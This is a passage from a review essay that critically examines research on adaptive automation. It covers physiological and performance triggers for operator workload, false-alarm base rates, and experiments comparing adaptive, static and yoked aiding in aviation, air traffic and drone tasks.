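- Without the help, the EEG score was significantly higher in heavy traffic than in light traffic. With it, there was no significant difference.
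- In heavy traffic, the EEG score was significantly lower with the help than without it.
- The students operated the interface significantly faster with the help available (p = 0.045).
- They also rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

Aricò and colleagues treat the ratings as confirming the EEG result, which overstates the evidence. However, the ratings covered the whole 15 minutes, so the easy part may have made a real difference look smaller.

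The study shows that the whole loop can run during a realistic job. But like many tests of performance triggers, it compared some help with none, so it provides little evidence about whether the trigger was a good one. A screen that hid irrelevant aircraft all the time might have worked just as well. The EEG score was both the trigger and one of the main outcomes, so the faster responses are more independent evidence that the help was useful.

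### How far the field has come

Classifiers have become fairly accurate on recorded data. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. Average accuracy was 85.6 percent in the 44 studies that tested models on people whose data had been used in training, and 80.3 percent in the 13 that tested them on new people.

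The gap of about five points probably understates the difficulty of moving a model to a new person, because the two averages come from different studies with different tasks. One of the best results for new people, 98.7 percent, came from ten men doing a simple memory task. Changing the task can reduce accuracy more than changing the person. Das and colleagues cite a model that was 95 percent accurate within one level of difficulty, 72 percent across levels and only 54 percent on a different task. Adaptive automation needs a model that stays accurate when the task changes, since every switch changes the task.

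Only 7 of the 75 studies tested their models with people in a closed loop, where a person's signals change what the automation does. Another 64 proposed a closed loop without building it. In one of the seven tests, 24 people drove in a simulator while the system used their gaze and the force on the steering wheel to adjust how strongly the car helped them steer. They kept to their lane better and reported less workload than with steering help that didn't adapt. Another system passed pilots' near-infrared signals to a language model, which chose cues to direct their attention.

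Kulkarni and Kuber looked only for closed-loop systems, but included those that responded to attention, fatigue and stress as well as workload. Only three of the 27 systems they found adjusted automation: a robot that worked alongside a person (17 participants), a powered elbow brace for rehabilitation (5) and a simulated driverless car that responded to its passenger's sense of risk (10). The others mostly showed people feedback about their own signals or changed the difficulty of a task. None of the 27 ran in an everyday setting.

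All of the systems reacted after the state had set in. A brain signal was supposed to give earlier warning than a drop in performance, and it may, but a system that waits for signs of overload still acts after the overload has begun. Nine of the studies reported delays of 15 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds, but these figures can make the systems seem faster than they are. The 15 milliseconds, for example, covers only the model's calculation, and the air traffic system averaged its scores over half a minute before it acted.

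Brain and body signals also take time to reflect a change in workload, and the delay can differ depending on whether the work becomes harder or easier. Feltman and colleagues describe an experiment with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in which one EEG measure took about 10 seconds to settle after the work became harder and about 45 seconds after it became easier. A system that relied on this measure could keep helping for much of a minute after the operator stopped needing it.

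### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that is right 80 percent of the time sounds useful. How useful it is depends on how often overload occurs. Suppose that an operator is overloaded for 10 percent of the time and that the detector is right 80 percent of the time in both states. In 1,000 periods of work, it would give these results:

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
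| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 80 of the 100 overloads, but 180 of its 260 alerts, or about 69 percent, are false because there are many more normal periods than overloads. For even half of its alerts to be correct while it still catches 80 percent of overloads, it would have to classify about 91 percent of normal periods correctly.

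This problem tends to be less visible in experiments because they often include as much hard work as easy work. The calibration recordings in the air traffic study were split evenly between the two. In a job where overload is rare, a larger share of the alerts from an equally accurate detector would be false.

A real detector may also be much more accurate in one state than in the other, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. In *One size does not fit all*, Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) trained classifiers on heart and pupil recordings from three members of their research team, who each worked on the Army's version of the task battery for 7 to 11 hours. One classifier predicted whether a person would rate their workload as high, and was right for 80.4 percent of the recordings.

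Most of the recordings came from trials with low ratings, however, so a classifier that labeled every recording "low" would have been right 71 percent of the time. The trained classifier detected only about 44 percent of the high-workload recordings and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the low-workload ones. Even at that false-alarm rate, about half of its alerts would be false if overload occurred 10 percent of the time.

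The harm from these errors depends on what the system does in response. Highlighting an aircraft unnecessarily does little harm, but taking the controls from a pilot who is coping well could cause the confusion that the automation was meant to prevent. A weak detector is therefore easier to justify when it triggers small changes that are simple to undo, or when its output is one of several signals in a hybrid trigger.

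### Who decides what counts as overload?

To train a classifier, researchers must label each recording as high or low workload, but they can't measure workload directly. Of the 75 studies that Das and colleagues reviewed, 41 based their labels on the task, mostly on its difficulty or how well people did it. Another 21 used people's own ratings, and the rest used fixed rules, grouped similar signals or combined methods.

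Labels based on difficulty don't account for differences between people, such as the experience and memory that Feltman and colleagues point to. If a flight overloads one pilot but barely occupies another, and both recordings are labeled "high", the classifier is trained on a wrong example. One remedy is to estimate both the person's ability and the task's difficulty, and base the label on both. Das and colleagues describe a study in which such labels produced better predictions and generalized better to new people and tasks.

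Ratings come closer to what the person experienced, but one rating for a five-minute trial can't show which seconds were hard. Experts may also understate their workload if admitting to a high one could harm their reputation.

Vogl and colleagues tried both kinds of label on the same people. Their classifier was right 70.5 percent of the time when predicting task difficulty and 80.4 percent when predicting the ratings. Much of this gap comes from the larger share of "low" labels among the ratings. On a score that corrects for such imbalances, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gap is smaller, with 0.41 for task difficulty and 0.48 for the ratings. With three participants, this is a hint that bodily signals track felt workload more closely than task demands.

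Kulkarni and Kuber found a more basic fault in many of the closed loops they reviewed. Some researchers define high workload by the signal itself, for example as raised theta, and then test how well theta detects it. A system can do very well on this test without detecting anything that matters to the operator.

### Will it still work tomorrow?

Even a well-trained classifier may be inaccurate by the next shift. A technician never puts the electrodes back in exactly the same place, and the quality of skin contact varies. Alpha and theta power also change with the time of day. If such a change raised every reading of the engagement index by 2, an operator whose readings were normally just below the threshold would score above it, and the computer would keep the task for no good reason.

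None of the 27 systems that Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed had been shown to remain stable from one session to another. Good accuracy within a session is poor evidence of that stability. Vogl and colleagues, for instance, appear to have split their data into training and test sets by 12-second window. Parts of the same five-minute trial could therefore end up in both sets, and a model could do well partly by recognising the trial.

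The usual solution is to recalibrate each time, as the NASA and air traffic systems did. That is easy in an experiment but tedious at the start of every shift, especially as a technician can take 15 to 30 minutes to fit laboratory EEG equipment. Headsets that people put on themselves take seconds, but their dry electrodes make poorer contact through hair. Kulkarni and Kuber found no study that ran the same system on both kinds of equipment, so nobody knows how much less accurate it would be with a headset.

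### Who else sees the signals?

Signals recorded to time the automation may also contain signs of tiredness, stress or illness, which makes them both hard to interpret and sensitive. An employer could use them to compare staff or to decide who is fit for promotion. Pilots who understate their workload on a questionnaire are protecting themselves from this kind of judgement, but they cannot do the same with a sensor. False alerts add to the risk, because a log of "overloads" could count against someone who was coping well.

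The NASA index requires only the latest 20 seconds of EEG and a baseline, so a system could discard the recording as it runs and store only a record of the switches. Small devices can also process the signal themselves, as one of the headbands in Kulkarni and Kuber's review did, so the raw signal need not leave the device.

Vogl and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one person were about 13 percent more accurate on average than those trained on all three people together. But building a classifier for one person takes hours of labelled recordings from an identifiable person, and checking it for drift means keeping some of them. An operator who agrees to this should know who holds the recordings, for how long, and whether a manager can ask to see them.

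## Does adaptive automation work better than fixed automation?

A trigger can fire exactly when its designer intended without helping the operator. Testing whether it helps requires comparing adaptive automation with fixed automation, because an improvement over manual work proves little about the trigger. The comparison is fair only if both conditions provide the same aid for about the same amount of time. The main experiments only partly meet this standard.

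### Giving work back to people who only watch

Adaptive systems sometimes turn automation off. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) put people in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while a computer handled the engines, and had to notice when the computer failed.

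During the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the computer's failures on the engine task. One group then got the task back for 10 minutes, regardless of their scores. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set criterion got it back, and in the control groups nobody did. After the computer resumed the task, both adaptive groups caught significantly more of its failures.

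So a short spell of manual work made people better supervisors afterwards. The experiment is weaker evidence about the trigger, because the group that followed a timetable also improved. Nearly everyone had been monitoring badly, so most of the second group may have received the same 10 minutes as the first. It is also unclear why the spell helped. People may have learned how the engine gauges behave, or the change may have made them more alert.

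A later study, with Mouloua again on the team, failed to reproduce the benefit. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, divided 60 people among five groups. Four groups returned to manual control of the monitoring task halfway through, using either the old or the new version of NASA's task battery on one of two kinds of screen. The fifth group never did. The return to manual control made no significant difference.

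This doesn't refute the 1996 result. If the groups were the same size, the control group had 12 people, and comparing them with the other 48 would reliably detect only a very large benefit. But Stader and colleagues found that monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the battery, so a remedy that works with one display may be unnecessary or useless with another.

### Adding help when the work gets busy

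Most adaptive systems do the opposite and add help when workload peaks. In 1997, Hilburn and colleagues tested this approach on experienced air traffic controllers. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) describe the experiment in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*. The aid, the Descent Advisor, calculated the paths of arriving aircraft, detected conflicts between them and recommended solutions. Controllers worked without it, with it all the time, or with it only in heavy traffic. Their mental workload rose least when they had the aid only in heavy traffic.

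Workload can rise less without reaching a lower peak. Suppose that it goes from 40 in light traffic to 70 in heavy traffic without the aid, and from 25 to 50 with the aid always on. If the aid comes on only in heavy traffic, workload goes from 40 to 50. That is the smallest rise of the three, but the peak is the same as with the aid always on. The controller has more to do in light traffic, which is useful if idleness is a danger, but this wouldn't prevent overload any better than static automation does.

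David Kaber, an engineer who has run several of these comparisons, began with automation that switched on and off on a fixed schedule. In his 1997 study of a simulated control task, longer periods of automation lowered people's workload ratings. Performance and situation awareness were better at low and intermediate levels of automation than with manual control or full automation. Because the schedule didn't respond to the operator, the study tested the effects of alternating between manual and automated control, but not whether it helps to switch in response to the operator.

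In a 2004 experiment with Mica Endsley on the same kind of task, the level of automation mainly determined how much work the system completed. Periods of adaptive automation improved performance on a second task, monitoring a gauge. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests that the automation freed people at the right moments to catch events they would otherwise have missed. This benefit is narrower than an improvement in overall performance.

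In 1999, Kaber and Riley used a second task differently, as the trigger for changing the level of automation. The reasoning is that a person with capacity to spare should do well on a minor monitoring task, so a falling score suggests that the main job is taking up too much of that capacity. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, count that study among the evidence for adaptive automation, and they used a similar trigger in their own experiment.

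Sixteen young adults each supervised one robot aircraft and one robot ground vehicle in five-minute simulated missions. They identified targets the aircraft had found, sent the ground vehicle past or around obstacles, and answered radio calls. They also watched a map and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed an icon jump two squares.

Halfway through the mission, after four jumps, the computer checked how many the person had caught. If the score fell short of a threshold of 50 percent, an automatic system took over identifying the targets until the mission ended. In the static condition, the same system came on at the same point for everyone. In the manual condition it never came on. The results were striking:

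| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Every difference between the adaptive and static conditions in this table was significant except the one for situation awareness, which rested on only two questions in each half-mission. (The article gives the adaptive advantage in noticing changes as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another. Its own averages give 35 percent.)

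However, the two automated conditions were almost the same. Participants flew 64 adaptive missions, four each. In 60 of them, the help turned on halfway through and stayed on, exactly as in the static condition. It didn't turn on in the other four. When the difficulty was high, every participant in the adaptive condition got the help.

Four missions without help cannot have raised the average by 15 percentage points. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the people who had not received the help, so the advantage remained even when the help was identical. Something other than adaptation must explain it. Chance is not a convincing explanation because the p-values are too small (below 0.02 for the map changes and below 0.001 for workload), so the conditions may have differed in some way that the article doesn't mention. The experiment is good evidence that automatic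 target recognition helps a busy operator, but it gives little support to the idea that deciding person by person when to provide it helps more.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adapting evens out performance. In the first easy adaptive mission, three people passed the threshold and went without help, while 13 received it. Afterwards, the two groups noticed changes about equally often. But a score from four jumps depends heavily on luck. People who happen to do well on such a short test tend to do worse on the next one, and people who do badly tend to improve, so the groups would have moved closer together anyway.

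The US Air Force's multi-drone experiments also favoured adaptive over static automation, as did a 2011 experiment by De Visser and Parasuraman with imperfect robotic aids. According to Johnson, people in the 2011 experiment reported less workload with the adaptive aid than with a static aid or no aid, and by the end they trusted the adaptive aid more than the static one.

### When adapting made things worse

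The main contrary result comes from *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012). Sixty students steered a simulated robot vehicle through a town, looked for armed people in its video feed, and reported when icons on a map appeared, disappeared or moved. The video and map tasks relied heavily on vision, while steering took little effort.

For 31 of the students, the automation beeped whenever something changed on the map, but they still had to find out what had changed. For the other 29, the automation drove the vehicle. Each student did four 24-minute scenarios, two with the automation always on and two in which it turned on and off. The map task alternated between an easy version, with about 4 changes a minute, and a hard one, with about 10.

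Taylor concluded that adapting the driving aid was "clearly detrimental", since it raised workload and lowered performance, and that adapting the beep had mixed effects. But the performance results were mixed for both aids. Students in both groups correctly reported fewer of the map changes when their aid adapted than when it was always on. The share fell from 59.7 to 50.3 percent with the beep and from 43.3 to 40.8 percent with the driving aid. However, the share of armed people they spotted rose from 71.6 to 77.2 percent with the beep and from 71.0 to 73.3 percent with the driving aid.

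The workload results also depend on the measure. Heart-rate variability suggested that adaptation raised workload with the driving aid and lowered it with the beep. The NASA-TLX ratings showed no such pattern, and the average rating with the driving aid was slightly lower when the aid adapted (63.9 against 66.3).

The schedule of the adaptive condition matters even more. The aid changed three minutes after the demand did, to imitate the time a real system might need to detect overload. Three minutes was a deliberate overestimate. In a scenario that began with easy work, it produced this:

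| Minutes | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 | 12–15 | 15–18 | 18–21 | 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Low | High | High | Low | Low | High | High | Low |
| Aid | Off | Off | On | On | Off | Off | On | On |

The aid was on for 6 of the 12 hard minutes and 6 of the 12 easy ones, and the totals were the same in the scenario that began with hard work. The "adaptive" aid was therefore no more likely to be on when the student needed it than when she didn't. She also had it for half as long as in the static condition, so students would probably catch fewer map changes.

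So the experiment shows that a slow trigger can do harm in work that changes every few minutes, not that well-timed adaptation is harmful. The brain-signal measure that took 45 seconds to settle after the work became easier would be much less of a problem in this experiment, but it would cause the same trouble in a job whose busy spells last a minute.

Operators can also dislike automated help that comes too often, even when it works. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision Making* tested a system that assessed the quality of a controller's decisions and was meant to step in before workload rose. Traffic flowed more efficiently and safely than under manual control. But when a lower threshold made the system step in more often, participants reported more frustration and accepted the support less.

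### Which part of the job should change hands?

The experiments automated very different things, which may explain some of their disagreement. A common model divides a task into four stages: taking in information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Kaber and colleagues applied adaptive automation to each stage of a simulated air traffic control task, which students performed while also monitoring a gauge. They recruited 47 students and used seven of them in a pilot study to set the performance criteria.

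The students adapted better to the switching when it affected taking in information or acting than when it affected analysing information or making decisions. The results also favoured adaptive automation over completely manual control.

One explanation is that automation that switches on and off is a little like unreliable automation to the operator, especially if it switches without warning. In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, people coped better with an unreliable aid when it supplied information than when it recommended decisions. This makes sense because an air traffic controller can look for aircraft herself if a screen stops highlighting them, but if a computer stops halfway through planning the order of landings, she has to work out its plan before she can continue it.

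But this can't be a general rule. The Descent Advisor in Hilburn's experiment helped with analysis and decisions, and switching it on in heavy traffic worked well. In Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment, people had better situation awareness when automation that switched on and off helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. The stage that is easiest to pass between person and machine may therefore not be the one where automation leaves people with the best situation awareness.

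Taylor started from a different idea, that an aid should relieve whatever mental resource is in shortest supply. This idea comes from Christopher Wickens, who argued that people have several partly separate resources, such as those for seeing and for acting. A second task that uses the hands interferes with steering much more than one that mainly requires noticing a signal. If Wickens is right, a designer can't tell what to automate from a single reading of "high workload".

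The driving aid helps tell the two ideas apart. It automated action, one of the stages that suited adaptation in Kaber and colleagues' experiment. But the students were overloaded visually rather than manually, so taking over the steering gave them little relief. They reported 47.8 percent of map changes correctly with the aid on, against 44.4 percent with it off. The beep raised the figure from 43.6 to 64.0 percent. The 2009 robot experiment fits this explanation, because the automatic system took over a visual task and people then noticed more on the map.

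The beep is a flawed test, though, because it announced the same events that the map task measured, so an improvement there was almost guaranteed. If it had freed visual attention in general, students with the beep should also have spotted more armed people than students with the driving aid, but they did not spot significantly more. They also reported more time pressure and effort. Taylor suggests that the beeps raised their workload by alerting them to changes they would otherwise have missed, which they then worked harder to keep up with.

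Designers should choose the type of aid before choosing what triggers it. Even a perfect overload detector, if it switches on the wrong aid, will interrupt operators when they are already overloaded and give them little help.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis adds

For a meta-analysis, Johnson searched for studies published from 2000 to August 2025 that compared a changing level of automation with static automation or manual work. The analysis combines the results of 35 studies from the 280 records found, which should reduce the influence of any single odd result. The start date excludes the experiments from 1996, 1997 and 1999 described above.

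Each study measured different things, so Johnson converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. In its basic form it is

g = (average with adaptive automation − average in the comparison condition) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. A correction slightly reduces g when the sample is small. The sign is reversed for workload, so a positive number always means an improvement. If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a g of 0.50 is a reduction of 7.5 points on the 100-point scale.

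These are the pooled results:

| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. For a g of 0.50, it is about 64 percent. By the usual convention, the workload effect of 0.50 is medium, though Johnson calls it large. Only about half of the studies found that people did their main task faster or more accurately.

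These averages don't show whether adaptive automation beats static automation, because some studies compared it with static automation and others with no automation at all. For example, if half the studies compared it with manual work and found an average g of 0.60, and the other half compared it with static automation and found 0.10, the pooled result would be 0.35, the figure Johnson reports. Most of that effect would come from having automation at all. Johnson doesn't report the two kinds of comparison separately.

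The analysis also counts adaptable automation as adaptive. If operators choose their moments better than triggers do, or worse, the average hides it.

The numbers also look like approximations. All the averages are multiples of 0.05, and all three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 in each direction. The width of an interval depends on how many studies measured an outcome and how much their results varied, so three identical widths would be unlikely.

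Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies but gives no values. This matters to anyone thinking of building such a system, because if the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.4 around an average of 0.35, about one system in five would make performance worse. With a standard deviation of 0.1, hardly any would. Readers can't tell from the article which is closer to the truth, because it doesn't list the 35 studies. Its references also omit two studies, from 2018 and 2020, that it cites for their workload results.

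The claim that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and performance triggers worst also comes without figures. It may be right, but most of the experiments with brain and body signals have been small.

The direction of the averages is more credible than their size. In *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) also concluded that adaptive automation generally improved performance. They found that it helped operators understand the automation and recognise its failures, although the research on failures was limited. The two reviews draw on some of the same literature, so their conclusions are not independent.

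### What short simulator sessions leave out

The robot missions lasted five minutes, Taylor's scenarios lasted 24 minutes, and the whole 1996 experiment took an hour and a half. Most participants whose backgrounds are known were students who had learned the task that day. Such sessions may overstate how much a new aid would help after a year, because novices have more room to improve, or understate it, because experienced operators would have learned when to expect a switch.

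Some recent studies do test professionals, but they tend not to compare adaptive automation with fixed automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on four versions of an adaptive system. The versions differed in how much explanation the display gave and whether the aviator could decline the help. None of them was fixed, so the experiment can guide the design of an adaptive system but can't show whether the Army needs one.

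The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the studies in Johnson's analysis measured skill over the long term. A main worry about automation is that people forget how to do what the machine does for them, and adaptive automation is supposed to prevent this by giving them regular practice. Two of the studies had people do the task manually after a session with automation. In one, people who had used adaptive automation did about as well as those who had used static automation. In the other, manual performance declined slightly after adaptive automation, apparently because the machine had done the critical parts.

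Whether the system hands tasks to the operator or takes them away probably matters here. A system like the one in the 1996 experiment gives the operator practice by temporarily handing a task back to her, although better monitoring for the rest of an experiment does not show that her skills would last for years. A system that steps in only when workload peaks leaves her to practise the easy parts of the job. She then gets little practice at the hard moments, which are already rare and which she will have to handle alone if the automation fails.

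## Does the timing of a switch matter?

The 2009 robot experiment couldn't show whether the timing of help matters, because almost every participant got it at the same moment. But the purpose of a trigger is to find the right moment. If a timer worked as well as an EEG or a model of the operator, designers could avoid a lot of work.

### What each control condition rules out

People may do better with adaptive automation because help arrives when they need it. They may also do better because they get help at all, whenever it arrives, or because any change in the work makes them pay more attention. In experiments with sensors, people may do better just because they believe the system is responding to them.

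A comparison with manual work can't separate these explanations. Researchers have used four control conditions that can:

| Control | What the participant gets | What it rules out if the adaptive group still does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yoked schedule | The exact sequence of switches that a partner's signals or scores produced | The amount of help and the number and pattern of switches |
| Random aiding | Help at random moments | The amount of help and the number of switches, if the experimenter matches both |
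| Timed aiding | Help that comes and goes by the clock | The rousing effect of change, if the number of switches is the same |
| Sham signals | A system that seems to respond to the participant but doesn't | The effect of believing in the system |

Suppose that a system monitoring Anna's EEG gives her the tracking task at 2 minutes 10 seconds and takes it away at 2 minutes 40. Her yoked partner, Ben, gets and loses the task at the same times, regardless of his own EEG. If people in Anna's position do better than people in Ben's, the likely reason is that the switches depended on their own state.

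The method has two weaknesses. First, if a pump fails at minute 6 in both sessions, Anna and Ben will probably be overloaded together, and Ben will get well-timed help by accident. This makes timing look less important than it is. Second, Ben may lose help just when he needs it. If he does, Anna's advantage is partly due to the harm done by his bad timing. To check for this, the experimenter needs another group that gets the same total amount of help in one unbroken period.

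With enough control groups, a researcher can split the benefit into parts. Suppose people score 60 on average with no help, 66 with continuous help, 69 with a yoked schedule and 74 when their own signals trigger the switches. If the effects simply add up, 6 of the 14 points come from the help itself, 3 from switching and 5 from timing. A researcher who compared only the adaptive and manual conditions would attribute all 14 points to the trigger.

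### Whose signals drive the switches?

Lawrence Prinzel, Frederick Freeman and their colleagues ran several experiments with yoked partners around 2000, using the NASA engagement index. In one that Prinzel describes, 36 people did the tracking task while rare tones sounded among common ones. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the adaptive group, each person's own EEG switched the tracking between manual and automatic. The yoked group got the same sequences of switches, and the third group got random sequences modelled on the adaptive group's.

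The adaptive group tracked more accurately than the other two groups and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX. Their brains also responded more strongly to the tones, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. Since all three groups had the same kind of help and similar amounts of switching, these differences are good evidence that timing matters.

The tracking scores have a possible flaw, however, because they measure skill only while a person is steering, and the adaptive group's EEG determined when that was. The two control groups steered at moments unrelated to their own EEG. The adaptive group could therefore have scored better because it was tested at better moments, even if its members steered no better than the others at a given level of engagement. The workload ratings and the responses to the tones are less open to this objection.

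Earlier tracking work from the same laboratory suggests that timing explains only part of the benefit. Under negative feedback, in which the computer hands over work when engagement falls, people tracked better than their yoked partners. But both groups tracked better than people under positive feedback, in which the computer hands over work when engagement rises. The yoked partners' switches did not depend on their own engagement, so some of their advantage must have come from the pattern of switching.

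In a further experiment, by Peter Mikulka, Mark Scerbo and Freeman, the yoked partners did as well as the people whose own EEG controlled the display. The 40 participants watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and pressed a key when the lines were 2 millimetres taller than usual, which happened once a minute. People usually get worse at such tasks over time. To counter this, the computer changed how often the lines appeared. Under negative feedback, it showed 60 pairs a minute when engagement fell and 6 a minute when engagement rose.

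People stayed about as good at spotting the taller lines throughout with negative feedback, but got clearly worse with positive feedback. Whether the changes followed a person's own EEG or a partner's made no significant difference in either case.

The groups under negative feedback may have done better because their task was easier, and their yoked partners had the same task. After the first 10 minutes, pairs of lines appeared significantly less often under negative feedback than under positive feedback. One pair in 6 is a target at 6 pairs a minute, compared with one in 60 at 60 pairs a minute. This explanation is simpler than the idea that intrigued Prinzel, that a pattern of changes could keep people alert without any action on their part.

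This experiment is weaker evidence that timing doesn't matter than it first appears. It had only 10 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for people's own signals. It also changed the pace of the work and left the person to do all of it, so it didn't test a change in the level of automation.

### Random and timed switching

Wilson and Russell had some success using brain signals to determine when to slow a drone down or alert its operator. Afergan, Peck and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload*, changed the number of drones instead. Twelve people guided between three and seven simulated drones to their targets while steering them around moving no-fly zones. Near-infrared sensors on the forehead estimated workload. The system added a drone when its confidence that workload was low averaged at least 80 percent over 8 seconds,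 and removed one when its confidence that workload was high met the same threshold. It then waited 20 seconds before making another change.

In the control condition, drones came and went at random intervals of 20 to 40 seconds, which the researchers had chosen to produce about the same number of changes. Everyone spent 10 minutes in each condition and wore the sensors in both, so belief in the system is unlikely to explain the results:

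| Average per person | Brain signals | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that entered a no-fly zone on the way to a target | 3.25 | 5.00 |
| No-fly zones entered | 4.75 | 7.42 |
| Drones needing attention at any moment | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Drones under control | 4.41 | 4.69 |

All of these differences were significant except the last. People reached about as many targets safely in both conditions, so they didn't avoid errors by doing less.

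This suggests that timing matters, but not necessarily that it has to be based on brain signals. Random changes can add several drones in a row and leave a person with seven for a while. The adaptive system would tend to remove drones before that happened. Afergan and colleagues report the average number of drones but not how long people spent with six or seven. If most of the errors happened during those periods, a rule that kept the number at four or five might have prevented them without any sensors. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about automation, because it changed how much work the person had, and the surplus supposedly went to other human operators.

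Switching on a fixed schedule can affect performance too. Prinzel describes a small experiment in which nine people did the tracking task with switches on a fixed cycle of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They tracked best on the 15-second cycle but also rated its workload highest. The switches didn't depend on any signal from the person, so the number of switches must have made the difference. An experiment on timing therefore has to keep the number of switches nearly equal across conditions.

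The US Air Force's comparison of performance-triggered and timed switches didn't manage this. Ruff and Calhoun explain that the timed group's level of automation changed at the frequency recorded in an earlier performance-triggered experiment. The comparison found no significant difference in performance.

The borrowed frequency was too low, so the new performance-triggered group had more switches. We can't tell from the results whether the extra switches helped people by keeping them alert or hindered them by interrupting them. Ruff and colleagues recommended repeating the test with yoked participants, which would have fixed the problem.

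The experiment was also too small to be conclusive. If the 24 participants formed two equal groups and the trigger improved performance by 0.35 standard deviations, the average effect in Johnson's meta-analysis, a test of this size would detect the improvement only about 13 percent of the time. A timer may be just as good, but this result is poor evidence for that.

### Help for the people who need it

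*Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system* (Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports the most striking figures in favour of adaptive timing. Participants did the map and video tasks from Taylor's experiment and received the same help, a beep when something changed on the map.

To allow for differences between people's bodies, the system first recorded each of the 62 students doing five minutes of the map task alone and five minutes of both tasks together. The software selected the EEG, heart, eye and blood-flow measurements that changed between the two conditions for that student, then checked for the same changes during the main test. Every 30 seconds, it analyzed the last two minutes of data. After three readings in a row suggested high workload, it turned the beep on and left it on.

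Students who hadn't triggered the beep after 10 minutes got it anyway for the last five. Teo and colleagues call this imposed aid. In the scenario that included both tasks, the results were:

| | Students | Map changes correct without help | With help | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive aid | 15 | 38.8% | 55.9% | 17.1 |
| Imposed aid | 47 | 43.7% | 52.2% | 8.5 |

The gain was twice as large with adaptive help, a significant difference (p = 0.01), and Teo and colleagues conclude that adaptive help was largely superior. However, they didn't assign students to the two kinds of help. Which kind a student got depended on how their body reacted, so the comparison reflects differences between the students as much as differences in timing.

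People who become overloaded may gain more from a beep, whenever it comes. The adaptive group also started about 5 points lower (not a significant difference) and finished about 4 points higher, so more than half of its extra gain was catching up. Some of this catching up would probably have happened anyway, because chance affected the first scores.

The schedule has another problem. For the first five minutes of the scenario, students did only the map task, and did much better on it, but the beep could come on after three minutes. Teo and colleagues measured performance over the first five minutes after help began, so the score for any student whose help came on that early includes some of the easier work. They don't report how many students this affected.

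In the scenario with only the map task, the two groups' gains in accuracy were small and similar. The adaptive group's false alarms rose from 0.9 to 1.6 on average, while the imposed group's fell from 0.9 to 0.5. So even if the trigger selects people who benefit from help when they have two tasks, it also turned on help for 10 students who had only one task and benefited little from it.

A fairer test would have played the beep immediately for half of the people who crossed the threshold and later for the other half, so that both groups contained the same kind of people.

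### Does believing in the system help?

Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed 27 studies of systems driven by bodily signals and found that only 7 checked for placebo effects, either by using a placebo or by keeping participants from knowing which condition they were in. They write that in the two with the most informative designs, fake feedback produced about as much improvement as real feedback.

The two studies don't quite show this. In one, all 24 participants saw a fake display that supposedly responded to their brain activity. They improved, apparently because the display was attractive and gave them the illusion of success. But no group saw real feedback, so the study can't show that fake feedback was equally good. The other study appears to be Mikulka and colleagues' experiment with the flashing lines, in which the yoked partners' task really did change, but in response to someone else's EEG.

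The evidence of a placebo effect therefore concerns a feedback display, not automation. A person watching a display has to change their own mental state, and hope may well help with that. Automation that takes over the tracking task lightens a person's work whether or not they believe in the system. Belief could still affect effort and workload ratings, so an experimenter should tell all participants the same thing about what the sensors do.

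### How much of the benefit comes from timing?

Timing probably matters, at least in some tasks. People tracked better and felt less workload when their own EEG triggered the switches, and drone operators made about a third fewer errors when the automation changed with their own workload than when it changed at random. The flashing-lines and Air Force experiments found no such advantage, but they were too small to rule one out, and Teo and colleagues' result provides little evidence either way.

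Nobody has measured how much of the total benefit comes from timing. That would take one experiment comparing no help, steady help, timed switches, yoked switches and switches driven by the person's own signals. The four conditions with help would need the same total minutes of it, and the three with switching would need the same number of switches. None of the experiments above had all five conditions.

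Busy periods should come at different times for different participants, so that a partner's schedule doesn't fit by accident. Everyone should wear the sensors and hear the same explanation. The main score should come from a task that the computer never takes over, to avoid the problem with the tracking scores.

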